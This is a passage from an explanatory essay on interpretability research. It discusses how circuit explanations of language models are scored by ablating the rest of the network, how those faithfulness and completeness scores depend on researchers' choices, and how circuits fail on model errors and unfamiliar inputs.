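One possible cause is that layers partly cancel each other's output. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured the cosine between what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. It averaged about −0.2 in five of seven model families. The next layer also opposed the previous one more strongly when the previous one had written more strongly, which would cancel part of any error in how strongly the previous layer wrote. They did not find this in GPT-2 or Microsoft's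 Phi models, so it is at most part of the explanation. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, report another effect of training in three large models, whose layers concentrate disturbances in a small fraction of the available dimensions.

However, networks do not always damp disturbances. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) tracks the most sensitive direction at each layer of Pythia models during training. Early in training, some layers shrink disturbances, but later every layer stretches that direction by more than the residual stream itself grows. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) reports that disturbances of 10⁻¹⁰ grow by a very large factor, whatever their starting direction, and attributes this partly to rounding. Such disturbances can still remain small, since growing 10,000-fold would bring them only to a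 millionth.

The plateaus give less reason to think that the parts an account omits are harmless, because an omission isn't a random perturbation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that models are more sensitive along directions that probably correspond to features than along mixtures of two such directions. The difference is small, since by my calculation from their fitted curves, a perturbation along an even mixture has to be about 5% larger to have the same effect. But *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites an earlier finding by Wes Gurnee that the errors of a sparse autoencoder disturb a model's output more than random errors of the same size.

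Omissions that look harmless one at a time can also change the output when combined, because the output stays on a plateau only while the total disturbance is small. If the output stays the same until a disturbance reaches size 1, two omissions that each shift the activations by 0.7 in the same direction will have no effect separately. Together they shift the activations by 1.4, which is enough to change the output.

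### The number of combinations

In a network with n components, there are n ways to remove a single component but 2ⁿ combinations of components to remove, counting the one that removes nothing. Ten components have 1,024 combinations. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³, so a computer that tested a billion a second would need around 7 × 10²⁶ years to test them all on a single prompt.

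Testing pairs takes much less compute. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three. The model's roughly 32,000 connections form about 512 million pairs, and testing them all would take about six days per prompt at 1,000 tests a second.

But interactions between pairs may not be enough to predict the effect of removing a larger group. With a third component in the cap, s = a + b + c. If all three equal 1, removing any one or two leaves the output at 1, and removing all three takes it to 0. In general, the effect of removing a group is the sum of the single effects, plus an interaction for every pair in the group, plus one for every three, and so on up to the whole group. Both Gong and colleagues and Vaidvanathan and colleagues use this formula. It is exact, but it has a term for every combination of components in the group, so it saves work only if most of the terms are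 close to zero.

There is little evidence on how often omitted parts act together. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) examines a model trained on biological cell data, removing features three at a time. In 94.1% of 5,000 cases the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the single effects, and in only 0.14% was it larger. The paper presents this as redundancy, and as evidence that the model has no gates that need several features at once. I doubt the second conclusion, because a threshold neuron that fires only when both of its inputs are active is such a gate, and removing both inputs also has a smaller effect than the sum of removing each. The result suggests that hidden backups, which would make the joint effect larger than the sum, are rare among the features tested.

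Measuring the effect of ablating a large group of components doesn't tell us the effect of ablating a smaller group inside it. On the name-completion task, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the published circuit narrowed the logit gap by about 4.8, while ablating all 144 heads narrowed it by only 3.7. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated.

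### What cheaper tests recover

A component's gradient is the rate at which the network's output changes when the component's output changes slightly. One forward and one backward pass give the gradients of all components, which makes them a shortcut for estimating the effect of removing each component individually. The estimate is the gradient multiplied by the change that removal would make to the component's output.

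The estimate can be badly wrong when the change is large. At a = b = 0.6, the threshold neuron has a gradient of 1 for each input, so the estimated drop in output from removing one input is 0.6, but the true drop is 0.2. With the cap at a = b = 1, both gradients are zero. This is correct for single removals but doesn't show that removing both inputs would lower the output. A third component that the output ignored would also have a gradient of zero, and removing it would change nothing, so neither test can distinguish a backup from a part that does nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that this can happen in general.

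Some methods average the gradient over several intermediate points. If we shrink a and b together from 1 to 0, the cap's gradient is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second half. The average is 0.5, so each component gets a credit of 0.5, and the credits correctly add up to 1. But we can't tell from these credits that either component alone would have been enough.

Gong and colleagues first remove a known group of components, then test each remaining component again. If removing b does no damage while a is present but does 1 unit of damage after a is gone, b is a backup for a. The change in a component's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed group, of every order, and measuring it takes only a few runs per component. They removed the three name-copying heads and looked for the eight known backups among the other 141 heads. A randomly chosen backup outranked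 a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. A gradient method did almost as well as theirs once they applied it both before and after the removal, so the main problem with gradients here is taking them only in the intact model.

However, the method requires knowing which group to remove. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the success rate fell to about 40%, which is worse than guessing. The method would also miss a component that matters only after both the main heads and their backups have been removed.

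Another approach is to keep the interactions small. If y = x₁·x₂ and both variables start at 1, raising either one alone by 0.1 adds 0.1 to y, while raising both adds 0.21, so the interaction is 0.01. Halving both changes cuts the interaction to a quarter. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a more general version for a component and the computation that bypasses it. If the later computation is smooth, the interaction is at most the product of the size of the component's change, the size of the bypass's change, and the greatest curvature of the later computation between them. If the later computation is linear over the range of these changes, the interaction is zero.

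This explains why the results of removal and addition had a correlation of 0.996 on a task where the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. But small changes to the prompt can also hide components. On the name-completion task, swapping the two names keeps the repetition in the prompt, so heads that help detect it no longer appear important.

Researchers can also ablate all the omitted parts together, which is how they usually score a circuit. For a given input and choice of replacement values, this single test includes every interaction among the omitted parts, so checking one account doesn't require trying 2ⁿ combinations. The test can't show which omitted parts matter, or whether two large errors canceled on that input. The number of combinations becomes a problem when researchers are choosing what to omit or want to predict what will happen after a change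 to the network.

Anyone with a neural network's weights can measure how any two parts interact on a given input in four runs: one with both parts, two with only one of them, and one with neither. Measuring the interaction among 20 parts takes about a million runs, and for the 144 heads of a small model from 2019 it would take too many to be feasible. Cilliers's worry about missing parts still applies in practice, because people can measure interactions individually but will never finish checking them all.

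## Measuring faithfulness by removing the rest of the network

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating the rest of the network and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. They normally report the result as a single percentage, which depends on several of their experimental choices as well as on the circuit.

### The test and its formulas

A researcher chooses a task, a set of prompts, and a metric for how well the network does the task. For subject-verb agreement, one prompt might be "The athlete that the managers like", and the metric could be the logit of "does" minus the logit of "do". She runs the full network on every prompt and averages the metric. Then she runs the prompts again, holding every component outside the circuit at its average output while the circuit's components compute as usual, and compares the new average of the metric with the first.

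Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the comparison as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m(M) is the full model's average score, m(C) is the score with only the circuit running, and m(∅) is the score with everything ablated. Subtracting m(∅) means that a circuit gets no credit for a score the network would reach without it. They also reverse the test, ablating the circuit and keeping the remainder. If m(R) is the score in that case, then

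completeness = (m(R) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so despite the name, a low completeness is good.

Suppose the full model scores 4.0, the circuit alone scores 3.3, the remainder alone scores 1.2, and the fully ablated model scores 0.5. The faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8, so the circuit recovers four fifths of the performance lost under full ablation. The completeness is (1.2 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 0.2, so the remainder recovers one fifth without the circuit.

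The reverse test is meant to detect backup components. In the cap from the previous section, two components each send 1 to a pair of neurons whose output can't rise above 1. A circuit that contains only one of these components still outputs 1, so its faithfulness is perfect. But ablating that circuit also leaves the output at 1, because the other component still sends 1. The circuit's completeness is therefore 1, the worst possible result for a circuit meant to be responsible for the behaviour.

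Arora and colleagues applied both formulas to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on four kinds of sentence that test subject-verb agreement. They chose each circuit using 300 pairs of prompts and scored it on 40 other pairs. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures.

That is a lot of compression, but they ablated only neurons and left the attention heads running in full. The scores therefore show that an account of this behaviour can leave out nearly all the neurons, but they don't show which heads it can leave out.

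### What the average can hide

A circuit can have a faithfulness of 1 without matching the model on any single prompt. Suppose the full model scores 4 on each of two prompts, the circuit scores 2 on one and 6 on the other, and the fully ablated model scores 0 on both. The full model and the circuit both average 4, so the faithfulness is 1, even though the circuit's score is off by 50% on each prompt.

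A circuit's score also depends on how researchers take the average. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied whether a model expects a person or a thing to come next. They paired prompts such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, with prompts such as "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for a thing. They ran the model on the second prompt while giving the circuit's connections the activations from the first, and measured how far the prediction moved towards a person, as a fraction. They calculated this fraction for each pair and averaged the results, whereas Arora and colleagues divide one average by another. If the full model scores 4 and 1 on two prompts and a circuit scores 4 and 0, the circuit gets 80% by Arora and colleagues' method, because it recovers 4 out of 5. Averaging the two fractions, 100% and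 0%, gives 50%.

Researchers also select the prompts. The four models that Punzo and colleagues tested showed the expected contrast on only 45% to 50% of 9,532 pairs, and they dropped the rest before looking for circuits. The scores therefore describe the circuit only on prompts that the model handles well. This filtering is standard practice and makes sense, since there is little point in looking for the mechanism of a behaviour that the model doesn't show.

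They also enlarged each circuit until its faithfulness reached 85%, so that figure was their stopping rule rather than a result. The circuit sizes are more informative. Reaching 85% took 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other three models.

A faithfulness score depends on which number researchers measure. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model in which at most eight neurons per layer can fire at each token. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigned a probability of 0.98 to "eat". They found 11 neurons that kept 95% of that probability when all the others were set to zero. Setting only those 11 to zero cut the probability to a fifth of the original. For 14 of 15 other prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached 95%.

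The circuit keeps 95% of the original probability of "eat" but only about two thirds of the log-odds, which are closer to the logit differences that other researchers use. The probability falls from 0.98 to about 0.93, so the odds in favour of "eat" fall from 49 to 1 to about 13 to 1. Zeroing all the other neurons also changes this model less than it would change most models, because nearly all of those neurons are already at zero.

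### The indirect-object circuit

Much of this procedure goes back to *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit for the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. The task is also called indirect object identification because the missing name is the indirect object, like "Mary" in "John gave a drink to Mary". The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect which name occurs twice, others steer the name-copying heads away from it, and the name-copying heads then copy the remaining name. When Wang and colleagues replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over similar prompts, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

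The circuit includes some heads that lower the correct name's logit. Leaving them out would probably have raised the circuit's percentage score, so the researchers seem to have included them to describe what the model does, even if that meant a lower score.

Wang and colleagues asked for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Their version of completeness was stricter than the formula above: the circuit and the full model should still score alike after the same heads are removed from both, whichever heads those are. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so they tested only a selection.

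Minimality means that the circuit contains nothing it doesn't need. Without this requirement, the best circuit would always be the whole network, which is perfectly faithful and complete but compresses nothing. Wang and colleagues counted a head as necessary if removing it changed the score once some other heads in the circuit were gone. Testing each head by removing it alone would wrongly reject backups, because removing a backup changes nothing while the component it backs up still works.

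Completeness can also be negative, which means the heads outside the circuit work against the right answer. Suppose ablating a circuit narrows the gap between the right and wrong names by 5 logits, while ablating every head narrows it by only 4. Completeness is then (4 − 5)/4, or −0.25, where the ideal is 0. The model does worse with the remaining heads than with no heads at all.

### What replaces the remainder

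When researchers ablate a component, they can replace its output with zero, its average, or its value on another prompt, which is called resampling.

In the restaurant network from the first section, a circuit's verdict can depend on what we substitute for the output of a removed neuron. Suppose the circuit keeps neurons 1 and 2, which respond to praise and complaints, and leaves out neuron 3, which adds 0.2 for each exclamation mark. For a review with two words of praise, two of complaint and three exclamation marks, the full network outputs 0.4 and recommends the restaurant. If we set neuron 3's output to zero, the circuit outputs −0.2 and doesn't recommend it. If we instead use neuron 3's average output, which is 0.3 when reviews average 1.5 exclamation marks, the circuit outputs 0.1 and recommends the restaurant. If we resample, using neuron 3's output on another review, the verdict depends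 on which review we pick.

Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores for published circuits are highly sensitive to seemingly minor details of the ablation. They concluded that a score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit, and that the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. In the name-completion task, for instance, the circuit itself has to detect the repeated name if the replacement values come from a prompt that repeats no name, but not if they come from a prompt with the two names swapped.

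*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) shows how easily this can go wrong. It studies how a model learns arbitrary labels from examples in its prompt. The prompt lists a dozen short sentences, each labelled "foo" or "bar" by a rule such as whether the sentence is a complaint, and the model must label a new one. The paper measures the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. A margin of 2 means that the model assigns the right label about seven times the probability of the wrong one.

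When the omitted heads of Qwen3-4B were replaced with their average outputs over ordinary text, the circuit did no better than a random set of heads or no heads at all. Those averages were so far from what the heads normally produce on this kind of prompt that the later layers could not use the result. With averages over matching prompts, the circuit did clearly better than the random set.

Their first attempt at resampling had the opposite problem. They took each replacement from the next prompt in their list, which contained the same sentences with a different pair of labels, so the omitted heads still supplied information about the right answer. With these replacements, a circuit of 79 heads beat the full model by 0.49 on one kind of label. After they corrected the mistake, the same circuit fell short of the full model by 0.28.

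### Scores above 100%

Gao and Gao say that in the corrected result, the 79 heads, out of 1,152 in the model, keep about 60% of the margin. They then studied prompts whose labels were meaningful words and found 110 more heads that mattered for those prompts. With all 189 heads, the circuit did better than the intact model. The table, calculated from their figures, gives the circuit's margin as a percentage of the intact model's for labels that are rare invented words, such as "zorp", and for labels that are symbols, such as "foo".

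| Heads kept | Replacement for the other heads | Rare words | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | Resampled | 59% | 49% |
| 79 | Average | 77% | 60% |
| 189 | Resampled | 211% | 262% |
| 189 | Average | 242% | 269% |

"About 60%" is right for two of the four results with 79 heads, while the other two are 49% and 77%. Unlike Arora and colleagues' formula, these percentages also don't subtract the score with every head ablated. If we subtract it, the resampled results for 79 heads become about 51% for rare words and 59% for symbols, which reverses their order.

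Both circuits also relied partly on the rest of the model. Gao and Gao replaced heads only at the last position in the prompt, where the model gives its answer. At every earlier position, all the heads ran as usual, including those that store which label goes with which kind of sentence. The test therefore covers only how the model reads the stored labels.

Part of a model can do a task better than the whole because some heads work against the answer. Gao and Gao call these heads brakes because they lower the score of whichever label appeared last, which offsets a bias towards recent examples. Ablating 24 of them nearly tripled the margin. The circuit of 189 heads includes many brakes, but ablating those outside it raises the margin further. Korznikov and colleagues likewise note that faithfulness can exceed 1 when the ablated neurons suppress the answer on balance.

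A score above 100% is therefore evidence that the rest of the network was affecting the output, but it doesn't show that the circuit contains everything important. Gao and Gao call the larger circuit complete within the layers that matter most, which is reasonable if they mean that nothing left out in those layers helps with the answer on balance. However, the smaller circuit is more faithful if faithfulness means how closely a circuit matches the model. Under resampling, its margin differs from the model's by 0.47 for rare words and 0.28 for symbols, compared with 1.26 and 0.89 for the larger circuit.

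Even a faithfulness score of exactly 100% doesn't show that the omitted components have no effect. If one omitted head adds 1 to the margin and another subtracts 1, leaving out both doesn't change the margin on that prompt. But an account that omits both will give the wrong margin on a prompt that activates only one of them.

The 189 heads don't meet the simplest form of the minimality requirement either, because removing any single head takes away at most 0.14 of the margin. Gao and Gao didn't run the weaker test that Wang and colleagues proposed, which removes other heads first. They do explain that the circuit can't be tiny because no head directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 needs contributions from at least seven heads. An account of this behaviour may have to describe a population of similar heads instead of naming one head for each function.

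### Causal scrubbing

The test described so far checks which parts a circuit needs, but not what the account claims about those parts. Neuron 1 of the restaurant network computes ReLU(p − 2q), so quoted phrases reduce its output. Suppose a researcher says that it counts words of praise. When she ablates everything outside the circuit, the neuron still computes its real formula, including the −2q term she missed, so the circuit can get a perfect score even though her description is wrong.

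Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests the description as well. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, break it down into two conditions. If two values of a component mean the same thing under an account, swapping one for the other should not harm performance. If a component is irrelevant under the account, replacing its value with any value it takes on other inputs should not harm performance either.

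If neuron 1 counts praise, swapping its value between two reviews that each have two words of praise should not change the output. One review in the first section had one complaint and two words of praise, both inside a quoted phrase. Neuron 1's value on that review is 0, and the output is −1.1. If we replace that value with 2, its value on a review with two words of praise and no quotations, the output becomes 0.9 and the verdict changes. The claim that neuron 1 counts praise is therefore false, which the standard test could not have revealed.

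Causal scrubbing can find this error only if the researcher's inputs include a review with quotations. It would also miss that neuron 2 multiplies its count of complaints by 1.1, because any two reviews with the same number of complaints give neuron 2 the same value, and swapping one for the other changes nothing. The method can show that a component distinguishes the inputs the account says it does without showing that the account has the right formula.

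The condition on irrelevant components is stricter than it may look. Suppose the answer is right whenever the output is positive, the circuit contributes 1, and an omitted component contributes 2 on half of all inputs and −2 on the other half. The omitted component's average is 0, so under mean ablation the output is always 1 and the answer is always right. Under resampling, the output is −1 half the time, and the answer is then wrong. Mean ablation doesn't reveal these errors because it removes all the variation in the omitted component.

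### Networks trained to have small circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the problem easier by changing the network. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could connect to only a few others. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance when everything outside the circuit was held at its average over the training data.

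The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those found in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well. Ablating a circuit while keeping the rest of the network made performance on its task collapse, as expected if the task depends on that circuit.

One of these circuits, which closes strings, is small enough to describe in full. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. The output of a second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output, which the model uses to close the string with the matching mark. The circuit has nine connections and 12 nodes, which include neurons and the channels they read from and write to.

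In a few cases, the researchers could also use a circuit to predict the model's mistakes. One circuit determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list sits inside another. It does so by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. They predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close a nested list with only one bracket. This happened both in the complete sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability. The result is better evidence for the account than a high faithfulness score, because the prediction came from the mechanism and could easily have been wrong.

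Gao, Rajaram and colleagues admit that their circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". To test whether they had described the components correctly, they forced each component in a circuit to take only two values, as if it could indicate only whether something was present. This preserved performance on some tasks but not on others. They also found that resampling the omitted components was a much harder test for a circuit to pass than mean ablation. Before scoring a circuit, they rescaled its outputs to fit the task better, and they say it is unclear whether this is justified.

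They still defend mean ablation. Holding a component at its average may push the network into states it never normally reaches, but they argue that this matters only if the circuit depends on the component, and that it should then hurt performance much more often than it helps. They conclude that mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is.

This may be true of their sparse models, but it doesn't seem safe to assume it elsewhere. In Gao and Gao's results, mean ablation gave a higher score than resampling for both circuits and both kinds of label. Ablating components that suppress the answer also raises the score, which makes it harder to assume that ablation will lower performance.

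They are more persuasive when they compare mean ablation with swapping activations between paired prompts, as Punzo and colleagues did. One of their tasks is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them leaves information about the name unchanged. A circuit can then get a high score without the components that look up the name, even though the model needs them for the task.

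The sparse models also need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers don't expect this approach to produce a frontier model. Their results show that short and fairly faithful accounts are possible for some networks that were trained to have them.

### Circuits that serve every task

Researchers can find a circuit that is both necessary and sufficient for a task and still learn little about how the model does it. Cutting off the electricity to a kitchen stops people from making toast, but it also stops them from making coffee, so the power supply is not a mechanism specific to toast. To rule out the possibility that a circuit plays a similarly general role, researchers have to check what else breaks when they ablate it.

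Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, made this check in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks including addition, name completion and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the model's components by their estimated effect on the answer and, in their main results, took the top 10% as the circuit for that example. The task's circuit included every component that appeared in at least half of those example circuits.

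Two automated methods ranked the components. When the components were attention heads and whole MLP layers, the circuits were consistent. The task's circuit covered a median of 89% of the circuit for a single example with one method and 78% with the other. For most tasks, ablating the circuit also did more damage than ablating a random set of components of the same size and type.

But these circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Li and Subramani compared how much accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit with the average loss when they ablated each of the other five tasks' circuits. If addition lost 60 percentage points without its own circuit and an average of 59 without one of the others, the difference would be 1 point, and the addition circuit would have little to do with addition in particular. The measured differences were 0.7 points with one method and 5.4 with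 the other. The circuits shared many MLP layers, which the model apparently needs for almost everything.

Li and Subramani got the opposite result with individual neurons. These circuits were specific, since ablating a task's own neurons damaged that task far more than ablating another task's neurons did. But they were not consistent across examples, and the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. An account in terms of whole layers is therefore too coarse to explain a particular task, while one in terms of neurons may describe little more than one example at a time.

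These results did not depend on the choice between zero and mean ablation, but they did depend on the ranking method, because the two methods often picked different components for the same task. The circuits the two methods found for one task had an average overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of components the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. With the first method alone, the circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

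Not all circuits may have these problems. Li and Subramani fixed the size of their circuits in advance, at several sizes from 1% to 30% of the components, instead of looking for the smallest set sufficient for each task. A researcher who builds a circuit by hand may well leave out the layers that every task uses. But faithfulness and completeness scores would not show whether she had, because both come from running the network on a single task. A developer who wants to remove one ability by deleting its circuit would need to know how much the other abilities depend on the same parts.

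## Whether an account holds on inputs it was not built from

An account that does well on the prompts researchers tried may still be wrong about the prompts that matter most. In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that short accounts are especially likely to fail this way. They say much of a large model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule gets right. Compression keeps the general patterns but loses these edge cases. Since the risks are often in the edge cases, an account can be accurate on average and still be useless for safety.

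An account that is wrong about one input in 10,000 scores 99.99%. If one input in 10,000 is dangerous, those may be the same inputs that the account gets wrong. A random test of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing no dangerous ones, and it takes about 30,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

A short account can keep rare cases if its author chooses to keep them. For example, it could describe only how the restaurant network treats quoted phrases. But researchers usually decide which parts to keep by averaging each part's effect over many prompts. A part that adds 5 to a logit on one prompt in 10,000, and nothing on the others, has an average effect of 0.0005, so it will almost certainly end up in the remainder.

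### Circuits that miss a model's mistakes

GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name on fewer than 1% of prompts in the name-completion task. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, checked whether circuits for this task make the same mistakes. They tested the circuit that Wang and colleagues built by hand and circuits from three automated methods. Under mean ablation, the circuits agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

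The hand-built circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 in these tests but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. Its overall agreement with the model works out to about 98.8% of prompts, slightly below the 99.1% for a far shorter account, "the model always picks the right name."

The model's errors may be close calls, which any small disturbance could reverse, so Zhang and colleagues compared them only with right answers that were equally close. The gap between how often circuits reproduced right and wrong answers shrank on some other tasks, but it persisted for every name-completion circuit. The rarity of errors among the examples used to find a circuit doesn't fully explain the gap either. On a set of hard science questions, a Gemma model got 38% of those examples wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections still reproduced 80.3% of its right answers and only 54.4% of its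 wrong ones.

They then looked for what the hand-built circuit had left out and made 63 additions to it, each a single attention head at one kind of position in the prompt. The model got 225 of 26,000 new prompts wrong. The additions raised the share of these errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement with the model on the other prompts fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions with the same structure never reproduced more than 41.3% of the errors.

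Some of the added heads carry information about the object in the sentence, which should be irrelevant, since Mary is the recipient whether John gives her a bone or a snack. But when the researchers replaced these heads' information about the original object with the information they would carry if it were a snack, 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors became correct answers.

These results support the claim that much of a model's complexity serves rare cases. The original circuit has 26 heads, and covering most of the remaining 1% of prompts took more than twice that many additional parts. The results also show that researchers can recover lost edge cases, at least when they already have examples of them.

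### Simplified models on new kinds of input

Those 26,000 prompts were new but of the same kind as the prompts researchers had used to find the circuit. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when the kind of input changes.

They first trained small transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer, on sequences of correctly nested brackets such as "([]{})". The sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict the right closing bracket when its opening partner was at least ten positions back. The models did this perfectly for familiar nesting patterns filled with different brackets, and almost perfectly for new patterns. On sequences with deeper nesting than in training, they were correct about 75% of the time.

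The researchers then simplified the second layer's attention head. A head's attention depends on how well a vector from the current token, the query, matches a vector from each earlier token, the key. One simplification kept only the strongest singular directions of these vectors. The other grouped the vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. The researchers built both simplifications from the keys and queries of 1,000 training sequences.

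A simplified model that kept just four directions made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the two often disagreed, even though the original was still almost always right. Clustering produced the same kind of gap.

The Eckart–Young guarantee for shortened matrices doesn't prevent this. It covers every input when applied to a network's weights, but Friedman and colleagues applied the same algebra to activations from a sample, so a direction counts as weak if it varied little in that sample. Suppose one coordinate of the keys ranges from −10 to 10 in the sample and another from −0.1 to 0.1. Dropping the narrow coordinate adds almost no error on the sample. But if deeper nesting pushes that coordinate up to 8, the simplified head may attend to the wrong bracket.

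In their models, the strongest directions seemed to capture coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but to miss finer ones that the model needed on new inputs. They suggest that adding deeper sequences to the sample might narrow the gap in some cases. This may not always work, because an essential feature can vary much less than others.

The simplified models usually generalised worse than the original, although simpler models might be expected to generalise better. For instance, the simplified model with eight directions did badly on some sequences 11 or 12 levels deep that the original handled well. Someone who relied on the simplified model would underestimate the network's abilities, which is more dangerous than overestimating them if those abilities are harmful.

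Another simplification, which used no sample, gave all of the head's attention to the best-matching token. It was faithful except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the original network and so made the network look more reliable than it was. Researchers therefore can't correct for such differences just by assuming that the network is more capable than its simplification.

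They found a similar gap in larger, four-layer models trained only on Java to predict the next character of code. When they simplified one head at a time, the predictions matched the original model's more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. With the worst-affected head simplified, which helps copy words from earlier in the code, predictions on repeated words matched 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. They found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because the surrounding code also gives clues about which bracket comes next.

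All these models were small, and simplifying a whole circuit could have larger effects than simplifying one head. But Friedman and colleagues cite related evidence from image models. A 2019 study by Hooker and colleagues found that deleting weights hurt accuracy mostly on a particular subset of images, which tended to be ones that people also find hard.

They also see a parallel in neuroscience. Researchers long studied the retina using simple bars and grids. Those experiments alone could not have revealed what some retinal cells do, because these cells respond only to an object that moves differently from its background.

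The AI Frontiers essay describes two similar, older cases from language models. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google. They found a convincing pattern, but when they switched to another dataset, the same neuron responded most strongly to quite different sentences. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind studied how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model answers multiple-choice questions. After months of work, they identified a group of components that seemed responsible, but these did less well when the format of the questions changed slightly, so their account was probably only part of the explanation.

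### Circuits across versions of a task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured how often such changes matter. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks: name completion, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads that the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C, and must say what box D contains. Versions of the same task differed in wording, number of items or kind of labels.

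Researchers found a separate circuit for each version of a task, using up to three models, and scored each circuit on other versions. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse than the other version's own circuit by more than chance could explain. Of 136 pairs of versions, the circuits transferred in both directions in 43, in only one direction in 86, and in neither in 7.

Some drops were large. In one version of entity binding, the prompt listed eight items. Rai and colleagues used questions about the first item to find a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B. Its faithfulness was 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth item. However, entity binding supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. All nine pairs for repeated sequences transferred in both directions.

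Using more varied prompts raises the scores, but it can also merge separate mechanisms into one circuit. For Llama 3.1 8B, a prompt set that was half addition and half entity binding produced a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuit built from addition prompts alone scored −0.17 on entity binding. About 98% of the connections in the mixed circuit also appeared in the circuit for one task or the other, so it was probably two mechanisms combined, but this was not apparent from its scores.

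As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before looking for circuits. They estimate how much each connection contributes to the answer on each prompt, group the prompts with similar estimates, and find a circuit for each group. This worked fairly well on the seven pairs that had failed in both directions. At least 87% of the prompts ended up in groups dominated by one version, compared with 50% for random grouping. In four of the seven pairs, the groups' circuits also clearly covered different versions. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Before applying one of these accounts to an unfamiliar input, people would need to assign the input to a group, and nobody yet knows how best to do that.

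Researchers can also find different circuits even when the model uses the same mechanism, because the search is unreliable. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes a prompt for which a standard method failed to find a faithful circuit in GPT-2 small. The same method succeeded when it searched using paraphrases of the prompt. The resulting circuits also worked on the original prompt, so the first search had missed a faithful circuit that existed.

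The effect of wording seems to vary. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports two groups of sentence templates whose circuits hardly overlap. But *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies larger models that grade text, found that rewording the instructions changed a circuit about as much as using a different half of the data. In one case, the circuits for the original and reworded instructions overlapped by 75%, while circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by 65% to 70%. A researcher who compares circuits across wordings therefore needs to know how much the circuits vary when the wording stays the same.

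### Accounts with a stated domain

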